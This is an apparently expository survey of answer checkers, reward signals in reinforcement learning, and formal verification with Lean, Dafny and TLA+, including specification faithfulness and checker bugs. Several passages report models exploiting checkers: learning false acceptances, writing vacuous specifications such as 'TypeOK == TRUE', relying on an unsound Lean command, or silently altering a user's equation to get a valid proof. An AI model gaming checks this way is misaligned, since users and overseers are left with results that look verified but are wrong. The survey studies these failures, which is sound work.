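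Counting problems are especially vulnerable to false acceptance, because their answers are whole numbers that quickly get large and being off by one is a typical mistake. For example, there are 40,320 ways to arrange eight books on a shelf, but this checker would accept any whole number from 40,316 to 40,324. On average it wrongly accepts 16% of off-by-one answers, but the rate is zero for small answers and 100% for large ones. Comparing whole numbers exactly would prevent these errors.

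### How many correct answers get through?

Researchers measure checkers on answers written by models, using precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o decided which answers were really correct, and two people who labelled 1,000 examples agreed with it closely. Precision was at least 98% everywhere, but recall varied:

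| Checker | MATH | Hardest of four mathematics sets | Average of the four sets | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The VERL checker mostly compares text and can't interpret LaTeX, which probably explains its lower recall. Answers to the general science questions, which include physics and finance, vary much more in form.

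Some answers equal the reference only in the context of the question. In one case, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a checker that deletes the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785. Similarly, 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same length of time. Tidying up spaces doesn't help in these cases, because the checker needs the units to compare the numbers.

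Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the models answering the problems got better. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, a smaller share than from weaker models. Reasoning models solve harder problems, which tend to have more complicated answers.

If a checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, a model's measured score is roughly its true accuracy multiplied by the checker's recall. A model that is right on 80% of the general science questions would score about 38% with Math-Verify. Lower recall on an unfamiliar format could also make that format look harder than it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in both a familiar and an unfamiliar format, but the unfamiliar one leads it to write its answers differently, which lowers the checker's recall from 95% to 80%. Its score would drop from about 86% to 72%.

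Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined answers that a checker had rejected. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and took the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models marked these again, and an answer counted as correct only if both approved it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of them and found one mistake.

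The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract applies it to the model's responses in general. The 87,000 answers were less than 9% of all those the model gave.

The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation came next, as when the checker didn't recognise k < −5 as the interval (−∞, −5). A few of the paper's categories are more debatable. The paper accepts 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7, but a teacher who asked for an exact answer would reject both. The true number of false rejections therefore depends on how much precision the question requires.

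### Asking a language model instead

A language model can read the question as well as the two answers, so it can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a small reasoning model converted the degrees to radians and accepted the answer.

Language models used as checkers usually accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports a comparison on 500 MATH problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

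Model-based checkers vary widely in how often they reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a language-model grader that made one error on 114 constructed MATH cases and rejected no correct answers. But only 18 of those cases changed the notation or spacing of a correct answer, so they are a weak test of unusual forms.

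A combination of the two kinds of checker works better. The rules go first, and the language model sees only the answers they rejected. If the rules have recall R₁ and the model accepts a share R₂ of the correct answers that they rejected, the combined recall is

R₁ + (1 − R₁) × R₂

On the hardest set of mathematics problems, Math-Verify had a recall (R₁) of 0.877, meaning it accepted 87.7% of correct answers. A small model trained to check answers had a recall (R₂) of 0.84. If an answer counts as correct when either checker accepts it, the formula R₁ + (1 − R₁)R₂ predicts a combined recall of 0.98. Huang and colleagues measured 0.976. Adding the model lowered precision only slightly, from 98.8% to 98.0%.

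Running the rules first helps when the model is small. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model alone recognised only 72% of the correct answers in this set, because it overcomplicated some easy cases. When the rules accepted those cases first, the two checkers together recognised 90%. However, the second checker cannot remove the first's false acceptances and can add more. False acceptances do more damage when few of the answers being checked are correct.

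### When the verdict is a reward

Developers also use answer checkers to train reasoning models. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

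Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is one half. Six are wrong, one ends in 1/2 and one in 0.5. The values of A depend on what the checker recognises:

| Checker accepts | A for 1/2 | A for 0.5 | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Only 1/2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
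| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, training discourages the correct answer 0.5 as much as the wrong ones. In the third, all the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem, even though it solved it twice.

Answer checkers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form often enough to slow training. Early in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, while language models marking the same attempts found none for 35%. By the end of training, the rule-based checker had rejected at least one correct answer for about half of the problems.

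They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without TinyV, a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. TinyV raised average accuracy on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other.

Much of this gain came from one test, which the researchers built from problems with hard-to-check answers. TinyV raised the first model's score on that test by ten points. Without it, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The old rule-based checker marked the other three tests, so it may have missed some improvement. Still, the evidence that fewer false rejections make a model better at mathematics in general is weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

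Huang and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence. Adding a language model after the rule-based checker raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. The gain was larger when they trained on general science questions, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond then rose from 41.4% to 45.0%. That is about seven of the test's 198 questions, so chance may account for part of the gain.

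Why don't false rejections do more harm? Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones, and its errors are otherwise random. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 − g and a wrong one gets f. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − g

As long as J is above zero, right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model should still learn, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the problems (J = 0.2) still reached 72.0% on the MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model stopped learning properly when 30% were reversed, so J isn't the only factor. At the same J, false acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections.

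Checkers' false rejections of unusual forms are systematic, and a model can learn to avoid them. Some models learned during training to put their answers in boxes because Math-Verify recognises boxed answers, which is harmless if users don't mind the box. In an artificial test where the checker rejected answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese. Models can also learn to exploit a checker's false acceptances, which raises the reward while real accuracy stalls or falls.

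### What the remedies cost

Stripping stray spaces, line breaks and full stops before the comparison takes almost no work, and in Xin's audit it would fix most failures of Math-Verify's default setting. Xin also recommends that researchers report the checker, its version and its settings with every score. This lets readers see when two scores aren't comparable, although it doesn't correct any errors.

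Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing questions with simple numerical answers, but then the model gets no practice with other kinds. Xu and colleagues trained some models on easily checked problems and others on a set with many hard-to-check answers, using the same rule-based checker for both. The models trained on easily checked problems scored about six points lower on their test of hard-to-check answers, although the two training sets may have differed in other ways.

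Using a language model as a second checker adds computing time. TinyV added 6% to the time for each training step. The combination that Huang and colleagues tested added 25.7% to training time, although its language model is about the same size as TinyV. That model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which probably explains much of the difference. A version of TinyV that also wrote out its reasoning did no better than the ordinary one, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19. Gupta and Joshi point out that the TinyV paper doesn't report how many wrong answers TinyV accepts, which makes its drawbacks hard to judge.

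A checker that grades stored answers more accurately doesn't guarantee better training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but training with it improved results by only 0.8 points.

Another approach leaves the checker unchanged and adjusts the training calculation for the checker's error rate. Developers must first estimate how many correct answers the checker rejects, which they can do by sending about 10% of the rejections to a small language model. In tests with deliberately added false rejections, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers' errors, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. It fails when the reference answers are wrong in the same way as the model's mistakes.

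Finally, a checker can abstain when its rules don't cover a case. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks for a torque in newton metres, where the reference answer is 6.79 Nm and the model answers 6.79. The rule accepts the bare number only if the question specifies the unit and the response contains a single final number. If the response has several final numbers or an unsupported unit, the checker abstains. This avoids guessing about unfamiliar forms, but someone has to write and test each rule, and a person or a language model still has to judge the answers the checker abstains on.

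## What does a machine-checked proof establish about the original request?

A machine-checked proof establishes that an argument proves a formal statement or that a program satisfies one. The guarantee is extremely strong if people wrote that statement carefully, however unusual the proof, but it may have little to do with the original request if a model wrote the statement. In one 2026 experiment, a program verifier accepted 99.1% of a model's programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no requirement about the result.

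### Statement and proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. One way to state Fermat's Last Theorem is this:

`theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

The first bracket introduces four natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The other brackets contain the hypotheses that a, b and c are positive and that n is greater than 2. The conclusion comes after the last colon. Leaving out even one hypothesis can make the theorem false. If a could be 0, for example, 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would be a counterexample.

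A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic and accepts the theorem only if the steps lead to exactly its statement. Names, style and length make no difference, just as renaming actions makes no difference to a plan validator. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one and the model will have to try again.

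Program verifiers do the same for code. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can write a postcondition, marked `ensures`, for what must be true when the code finishes, and a precondition, marked `requires`, to restrict the inputs. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets its postconditions for every allowed input, including those no test would try.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

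In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), it worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading those lines at one per second without a break would take five months.

To know what Claude proved, a reader needs only the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of natural numbers and powers. Some of the intermediate theorems may differ from what Claude meant to write, but the final result still holds because the kernel has checked that it follows from what they prove.

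It takes longer to specify software than to state Fermat's theorem. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of security properties for the code library behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a formal description of the processor's behavior. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specifications. At 50 lines to a page, the trusted part would fill about 500 pages, which is a lot to review but far less than the proof.

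Anthropic and its partner Theorem found that existing tests could supply specifications with less work. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small programs that pass each input to a library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 such libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

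A fuzzing run tries only some inputs, and there are more than four billion possible inputs of just four bytes. The proofs show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

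EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee limited to 239 entry points, which are particular ways of calling the libraries. The libraries may have other bugs. The guarantee also assumes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.

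The property itself is also modest, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy it if it never crashed. The property is still very useful because attackers often exploit memory errors. But people can specify "does not crash" in much the same way for any library, whereas the correct output of an image decoder needs its own specification.

### When 2 − 3 is 0

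The statements in these examples came from people or from tests people had written. When a model translates a request into Lean, ordinary symbols can change meaning without warning.

Lean requires every operation to return a value of the right type. The difference of two natural numbers must therefore be a natural number, and since −1 isn't one, Lean's definition makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1 / 2 is also 0. If nothing indicates otherwise, Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers. Here is what happens to some simple equations:

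| Lean statement | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `2 - 3 + 3 = 2` | True | False, because the left side is 3 |
| `1 / 2 + 1 / 2 = 1` | True | False, because the left side is 0 |
| `10 * (1 / 2) = 0` | False | True |
| `3 - 5 = 4 - 5` | False | True, because both sides are 0 |

A model that writes one of the last two statements can prove it, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Writing `(1 : ℚ) / 2` makes the numbers rational, so the result is one half, as expected.

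These conventions are well documented, and they save experts from having to justify every subtraction and division. But for a model that has read far more ordinary mathematics than Lean, they create the same problem as base 9, because familiar symbols follow slightly different rules.

The choice of number type can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an essay from the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the step like this:

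`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

The translation makes x a natural number, but 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no x satisfies the hypothesis that 3ˣ = 5. In standard logic, anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51, 45 or any other number. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. If x were a real number, the hypothesis could hold and a false answer would have no proof.

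A misread notation can get past the checker in a simpler way. Suppose a user wants a proof of the base-9 sum 15 + 26 = 42. A correct translation would be `(1*9 + 5) + (2*9 + 6) = 4*9 + 2`, which is true because both sides equal 38. A model that overlooks the base would fail to prove `15 + 26 = 42`. It might then decide that the user made a mistake, change 42 to 41 and deliver a valid proof of the wrong equation.

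### Programs with nothing to prove

Language models also write the requirements for their own programs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what those requirements contain. They first reproduced a system that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and the system converts it to Python after verification. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted three sets of programming problems ten times each. The last two columns of the table are shares of the accepted programs:

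| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Had a postcondition tied to a separate requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

To count in the last column, a program needed a postcondition that mentions a function or condition defined in a separate specification file. This tests only the postcondition's form, so it can wrongly fail or pass a program. The postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` describes exactly what a doubling program should do, but it fails because it refers to nothing outside the program. A postcondition that only requires a separate, always-true condition would pass. The 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition are therefore stronger evidence than the 98.1% that failed the test.

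Much of this probably comes from the prompt. Li and colleagues included a worked example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word. It has the heading of a method (a named piece of code) with no postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which are tests such as expecting the output 7 for a certain input. Dafny assumes every `expect` statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. A model that follows the example will write tests instead of the postconditions a verifier needs.

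Vempaty and colleagues call this explanation plausible but unproven, since they didn't vary the prompt alone. Two other results support it. The share in the last column hardly changed as the problems got harder, and Opus 4.7 did write postconditions in a second system that required them. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about what a "verified" label can hide than about what the model can do.

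For the programs without postconditions, Dafny still proved some properties, such as that they finish and never read past the end of a list. It did not prove that they return the right answer. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 passed an extended set of tests. At least 355 accepted programs, or 22%, therefore gave a wrong result on some input.

Programs with a postcondition did worse on the ordinary tests than those without one, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points depending on the problem set. The model may have written postconditions more often for difficult problems, and the comparison doesn't correct for this, so it doesn't show that postconditions do harm.

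### The maximum of a list

Vempaty and colleagues use a small task, returning the largest number in a list, to show how a missing requirement differs from a weak one. In their first version, the specification file contains a good definition of the maximum, but the program never refers to it, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result. In the second version, the program refers to the definition, but the definition accepts any number that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes.

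Strengthening the requirement by one condition isn't enough. Here are five possible postconditions for a result m, each with a wrong program that would meet it if there is one:

| Postcondition | Wrong program that meets it | Result for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always returns 0 | 0 |
| m is not negative | Always returns 0 | 0 |
| m is at least as large as every number in the list | Returns the maximum plus 1 | 8 |
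| m is in the list | Returns the first number | 5 |
| m is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None | 7 |

The last postcondition needs a precondition, because an empty list has no maximum. The programmer can write `requires |nums| > 0`, where `|nums|` is the length of the list. If a model writes `<` instead of `>`, the precondition can only be met by a list of negative length. No such list exists, so Dafny would accept any program, for the same reason that Lean would accept the theorem about 3ˣ = 5.

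Even the best postcondition in the table depends on what the numbers mean. If the list contains software versions, 1.10 is later than 1.9. A specification that treats them as decimals requires 1.9 as the result, so Dafny would reject the program that the user wanted. This false rejection would push a model towards the wrong program each time it tried again.

### A stricter pipeline

The second system Vempaty and colleagues tested is their own. It uses several agents, all based on Opus 4.7, to write specifications, programs and proofs separately. Every component must have a postcondition that refers to the separate specification, and the program must also give the right output for the examples in the problem. The system converts the results to Rust, another programming language.

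On one set of problems, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts (52%) produced a fully verified program, meaning one that passed every check, but 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts (22%) produced a fully verified program, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. The system therefore gave up much of its coverage and still delivered some programs that were wrong according to the tests.

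A verified program with a good specification could still fail the hidden tests if the conversion from Dafny to Rust introduced errors, or if some of the tests were faulty, as many reference answers in other benchmarks are. A program can also be right even though its specification is weak. On the harder set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed four further checks, one of which tried the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Counting failed programs can therefore miss many poor specifications. That may not matter much to a user who only wants a working program, but it matters more to someone who relies on the proof for inputs the tests never reached.

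Training can make weak requirements more common. *TLA-Prover* (2026) concerns TLA+, a language for describing how systems such as databases and network protocols change from one state to the next. A model checker explores the states such a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If a language model writes the rule `TypeOK == TRUE`, which is true in every state, the model checker will accept it for any system. A developer who rewards the language model for passing the check also rewards it for writing rules like this one.

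### The specification a model remembers

A specification can also be detailed and sensible but describe the wrong system. Tolmach and Klaus report an example from the SysMoBench benchmark. Its researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft. Raft is a published method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

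This is the same mistake as answering 41 to a base-9 sum. The published specification was more familiar than Etcd's own code. A model checker can't detect the substitution because it receives only the TLA+ text, not the code.

A smaller difference can have the same effect. In a specification of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates servers, the model stored votes in a set. If a server voted for A and then B, the set contained both votes. The real program keeps one entry per server, so the vote for B replaces the vote for A. Any proof about the set would therefore apply to an election in which servers can vote twice.

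In SysMoBench, leading models' specifications scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning. This is worse than the best results on logic puzzles, probably because the material is harder and the model has more definitions to choose from.

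Runtime Verification sells verification, so it has an interest in stressing how much expert work remains. But its essay is positive about using AI to find bugs, and its examples come from other groups.

### Faults in Lean benchmarks

Researchers measure how well models prove theorems with benchmarks of Lean statements. Since the kernel checks every proof, people often assume that the scores are reliable. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, tested this by auditing five widely used benchmarks in 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total. Their programs produced 4,833 findings. The main kinds were:

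| Finding | Count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The divisor could be zero | 1,518 | Lean gives 2 / 0 = 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers could go below zero | 796 | Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0 |
| A function could receive a value outside its usual range | 540 | Lean's real square root of −1 is 0 |
| Division of whole numbers could round | 538 | Lean gives 1 / 2 = 0 |
| The file assumes a statement as an axiom | 199 | A model could cite the axiom as its proof |
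| The statement has a counterexample | 79 | Nobody can prove it |

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings that something could go wrong, and some problems appear in several versions of the same benchmark, so the total is not a count of broken problems. The researchers had a language model review the warnings for one benchmark, and it dismissed about a third of them.

The most reliable figure is the 398 faults that a program could demonstrate, for instance by finding numbers that make the statement false. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, mostly because its files assume statements as axioms. The other four benchmarks have 190 demonstrated faults in almost 10,000 problems, or about 2%. The true share of bad statements is probably well above that, because these programs can't detect a statement that is valid Lean but means something else.

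Some of the other errors are easy to miss. A CombiBench problem involves the smallest period of a repeating sequence, which is the smallest number of places after which it repeats. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period, but it didn't exclude 0, as a person would without thinking. Every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by no places changes nothing, so the requirement was impossible to meet and any conclusion followed from it.

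In a ProverBench problem, the mathematics was wrong before anyone translated it. The problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x

For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The correct formula swaps x and u, giving x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are then 16. The Lean version also omitted the definition of u, so a faithful translation of the problem would have included that definition but kept the incorrect formula.

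Leaving something out can make a theorem easier or harder to prove. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds. The Lean version contained only the inequality, so it was easier to prove. A missing hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder to prove, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases, such as a = 0 in Fermat's theorem.

Even experts can find such omissions hard to judge. One of the paper's examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version leaves out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the condition as necessary, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions under the axioms that Lean's mathematical library uses. The Lean version is therefore true, although it is a different theorem from the one in the textbook.

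### What faulty statements do to the results

Faulty benchmark statements can lower or raise a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two small proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Correcting statements in the ProofNet benchmark that were too weak lowered the scores of the tested models. The two effects can partly cancel out, leaving a score that looks plausible but is wrong.

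Someone who wants an answer can notice when the formal statement is false, because no proof of it will pass the checker. But the checker won't flag a weak or vacuous statement, which may be easy to prove.

Checking can therefore concentrate the bad statements among the successes. Let h be the share of statements that are faithful to the request, a the chance that the model proves a faithful one, and b the chance that it proves an unfaithful one. The share of proved statements that are faithful is then

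h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

As an invented example, suppose 80% of the statements are faithful, and the model proves 20% of those because the problems are hard. If it proves 60% of the unfaithful statements because they are easier, only 57% of its proved statements are faithful. If it proves just 5% of the unfaithful ones because most of them are false, the figure is 94%. Since an unfaithful statement can be easier to prove than the original problem, an unexpectedly easy proof of a hard problem is a reason to reread the statement.

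Some research problems have been translated into Lean incorrectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. In another problem on the list, the translation required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. A published formal statement can therefore still be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is less likely to be mistranslated because its statement is short, uses only elementary definitions and has been familiar for centuries.

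### Bugs in the checkers

All this assumes that the checker does its own job correctly. Checkers are programs too, and they sometimes have bugs that make them unsound.

In versions of Lean before 4.20, the `apply?` command could report success for a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs that DeepSeek reported for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The kernel wasn't at fault, and Lean's developers have since fixed the command. But the model was trained by reinforcement learning with accepted proofs as the reward, which encourages any output that the system accepts. Another command, `native_decide`, lets Lean accept the result of compiled code. This saves time, but compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

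One protection is to have several people write the kernel independently. Slides from Lean (2026) list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a public website compares them. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. This works for Lean because its kernel is small enough to write more than once.

The proof also doesn't cover the software that the verified program runs on. The blog post *who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common program for compressing data, and finding a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes outside its assigned memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof about zlib relied on the assumption that this code worked.

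Other verification tools have had similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, by feeding it randomly generated code. In a later project, researchers tested commercial tools that chip designers use to check whether a circuit matches its description. They generated complicated designs built to be equivalent to trivial ones, so they knew the right verdict in advance. Several of the tools had soundness bugs, which their makers have since fixed.

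*Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, December 2026) describes the most recent test of this kind, in which a program generated about 20 million TLA+ specifications and ran them through two established model checkers, TLC and Apalache. If the checkers disagreed on a specification, something was wrong. The program also rewrote specifications in equivalent forms to see whether a verdict changed, much as Xin did with answer checkers. For some specifications, the rules that would fail were known in advance.

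Konnov reports 110 findings, including 22 incorrect verdicts. Apalache gave 17 of these, TLC four, and a new model checker called Manyan one. Another nine findings concerned performance, 14 concerned error codes, and Konnov lists the remaining 65 under "other". Konnov ran more than 90 rounds of tests on the older tools and only a few on Manyan, so Manyan's single wrong verdict doesn't show that it is the most reliable of the three. How well the new tools work matters because AI has made them much quicker to write, and several appeared in 2026.

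One of the bugs came from a difference in rounding. TLC rounds a quotient down, so −7 divided by 2 is −4. Part of Apalache used the rule of the programming language it is written in, which rounds towards zero and gives −3. A person translating between the two languages could easily make the same mistake. Another bug made Apalache treat a set with one element as empty, so it ignored some of a system's possible starting states and missed real errors.

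The 22 wrong verdicts in 20 million specifications don't give an error rate, because each finding is a type of bug that may have appeared many times, and the specifications were random. Most were also much stranger than anything an engineer would write. Konnov says that nobody would hand-write two of the formulas that exposed bugs, but that automatic translation could produce them. If a language model or another program writes the specifications, the checker may therefore receive the kind of input its developers have tested least.

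## Can a system detect that it has misread the input?

A system can catch some of its misreadings if part of it rechecks the original text. In an October 2026 test, translating formal statements into English and comparing the result with the request scored 88% to 93%. A model that looked at the request and the formal statement together scored 80% to 84%. Such methods fail when the second reading repeats the first one's mistake. The strictest systems avoid nearly all errors by declining to answer some questions, and one declined three quarters of them.

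### Why the tool can't tell

A calculator that receives `15 + 26` returns 41 whether the user meant base 9 or decimal, because the words "in base 9" never reach it. A solver, a proof checker or any other program that receives only the model's translation of the input has the same limitation.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) includes a manual check of 50 translated reasoning steps that a solver had accepted. Of these, 46 were faithful to the text, three made a stronger claim than the original, and one treated a property as a particular thing. With only 50 steps, the true share of faithful translations could be from 81% to 97%.

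Some part of the system therefore has to read the original text again. The most important factor is how likely this second reading is to repeat the first mistake.

### Translating back into ordinary language

In back-translation, one model describes the formal version in plain English without seeing the request. Another model then compares this description with the request. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give an example in which the request was to remove the front element of a list `a` and return the rest as `c`. The Dafny postcondition was:

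`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

Dafny counts positions from 0 and excludes the end position of a range, so this range keeps everything except the last element. The first model described it that way, and the second detected that the request was about the front.

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. They planted errors in some pairs and rewrote other statements without changing their meaning, so that a model couldn't do well just by noticing edits. The scores below are the average of two percentages, the share of right statements accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected:

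| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares request and formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, with the same list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the correct statements. In Lean, back-translation caught fewer of the incorrect statements than the single model with the list (88.4% against 95.9%).

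Hiding the request from the first model helps. When that model could see the request, the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because its descriptions shifted towards what the user had asked for. But a stronger model may not need the extra step. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 with a single comparison, and a version of back-translation brought it to within a point of what the list alone achieved.

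A back-translation can also correct the error it is supposed to reveal. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) plants errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as 300 instead of 30, and has a model translate the manuals back into English. If the model writes 30 again, an English-speaking reviewer won't see the error. Comparing the description with the request can fail too, since a model that overlooks "in base 9" in the request will accept a description that doesn't mention a base.

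*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by matching the two texts clause by clause in both directions, which should expose conditions the translation left out or added.

A longer version uses a solver for the final comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translated Texas laws into formulas, described the formulas in English and translated those descriptions back into formulas. A solver then checked whether the first and second formulas were equivalent. In a separate comparison of the English texts, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed.

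But the solver compares two formulas that were both produced after the first reading. If the first formula is a misreading, such as `15 + 26 = 41`, describing it and translating it back accurately will reproduce it, and the check will pass. Clark and Katz (2026) measured this weakness in *FOL-Proof*, using small models from 2024. On simple sentences, their version of the round trip accepted 78% of the formulas with planted errors. On long sentences, it rejected 99% of the correct formulas, probably because the models introduced new errors during the round trip.

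### Comparing independent translations

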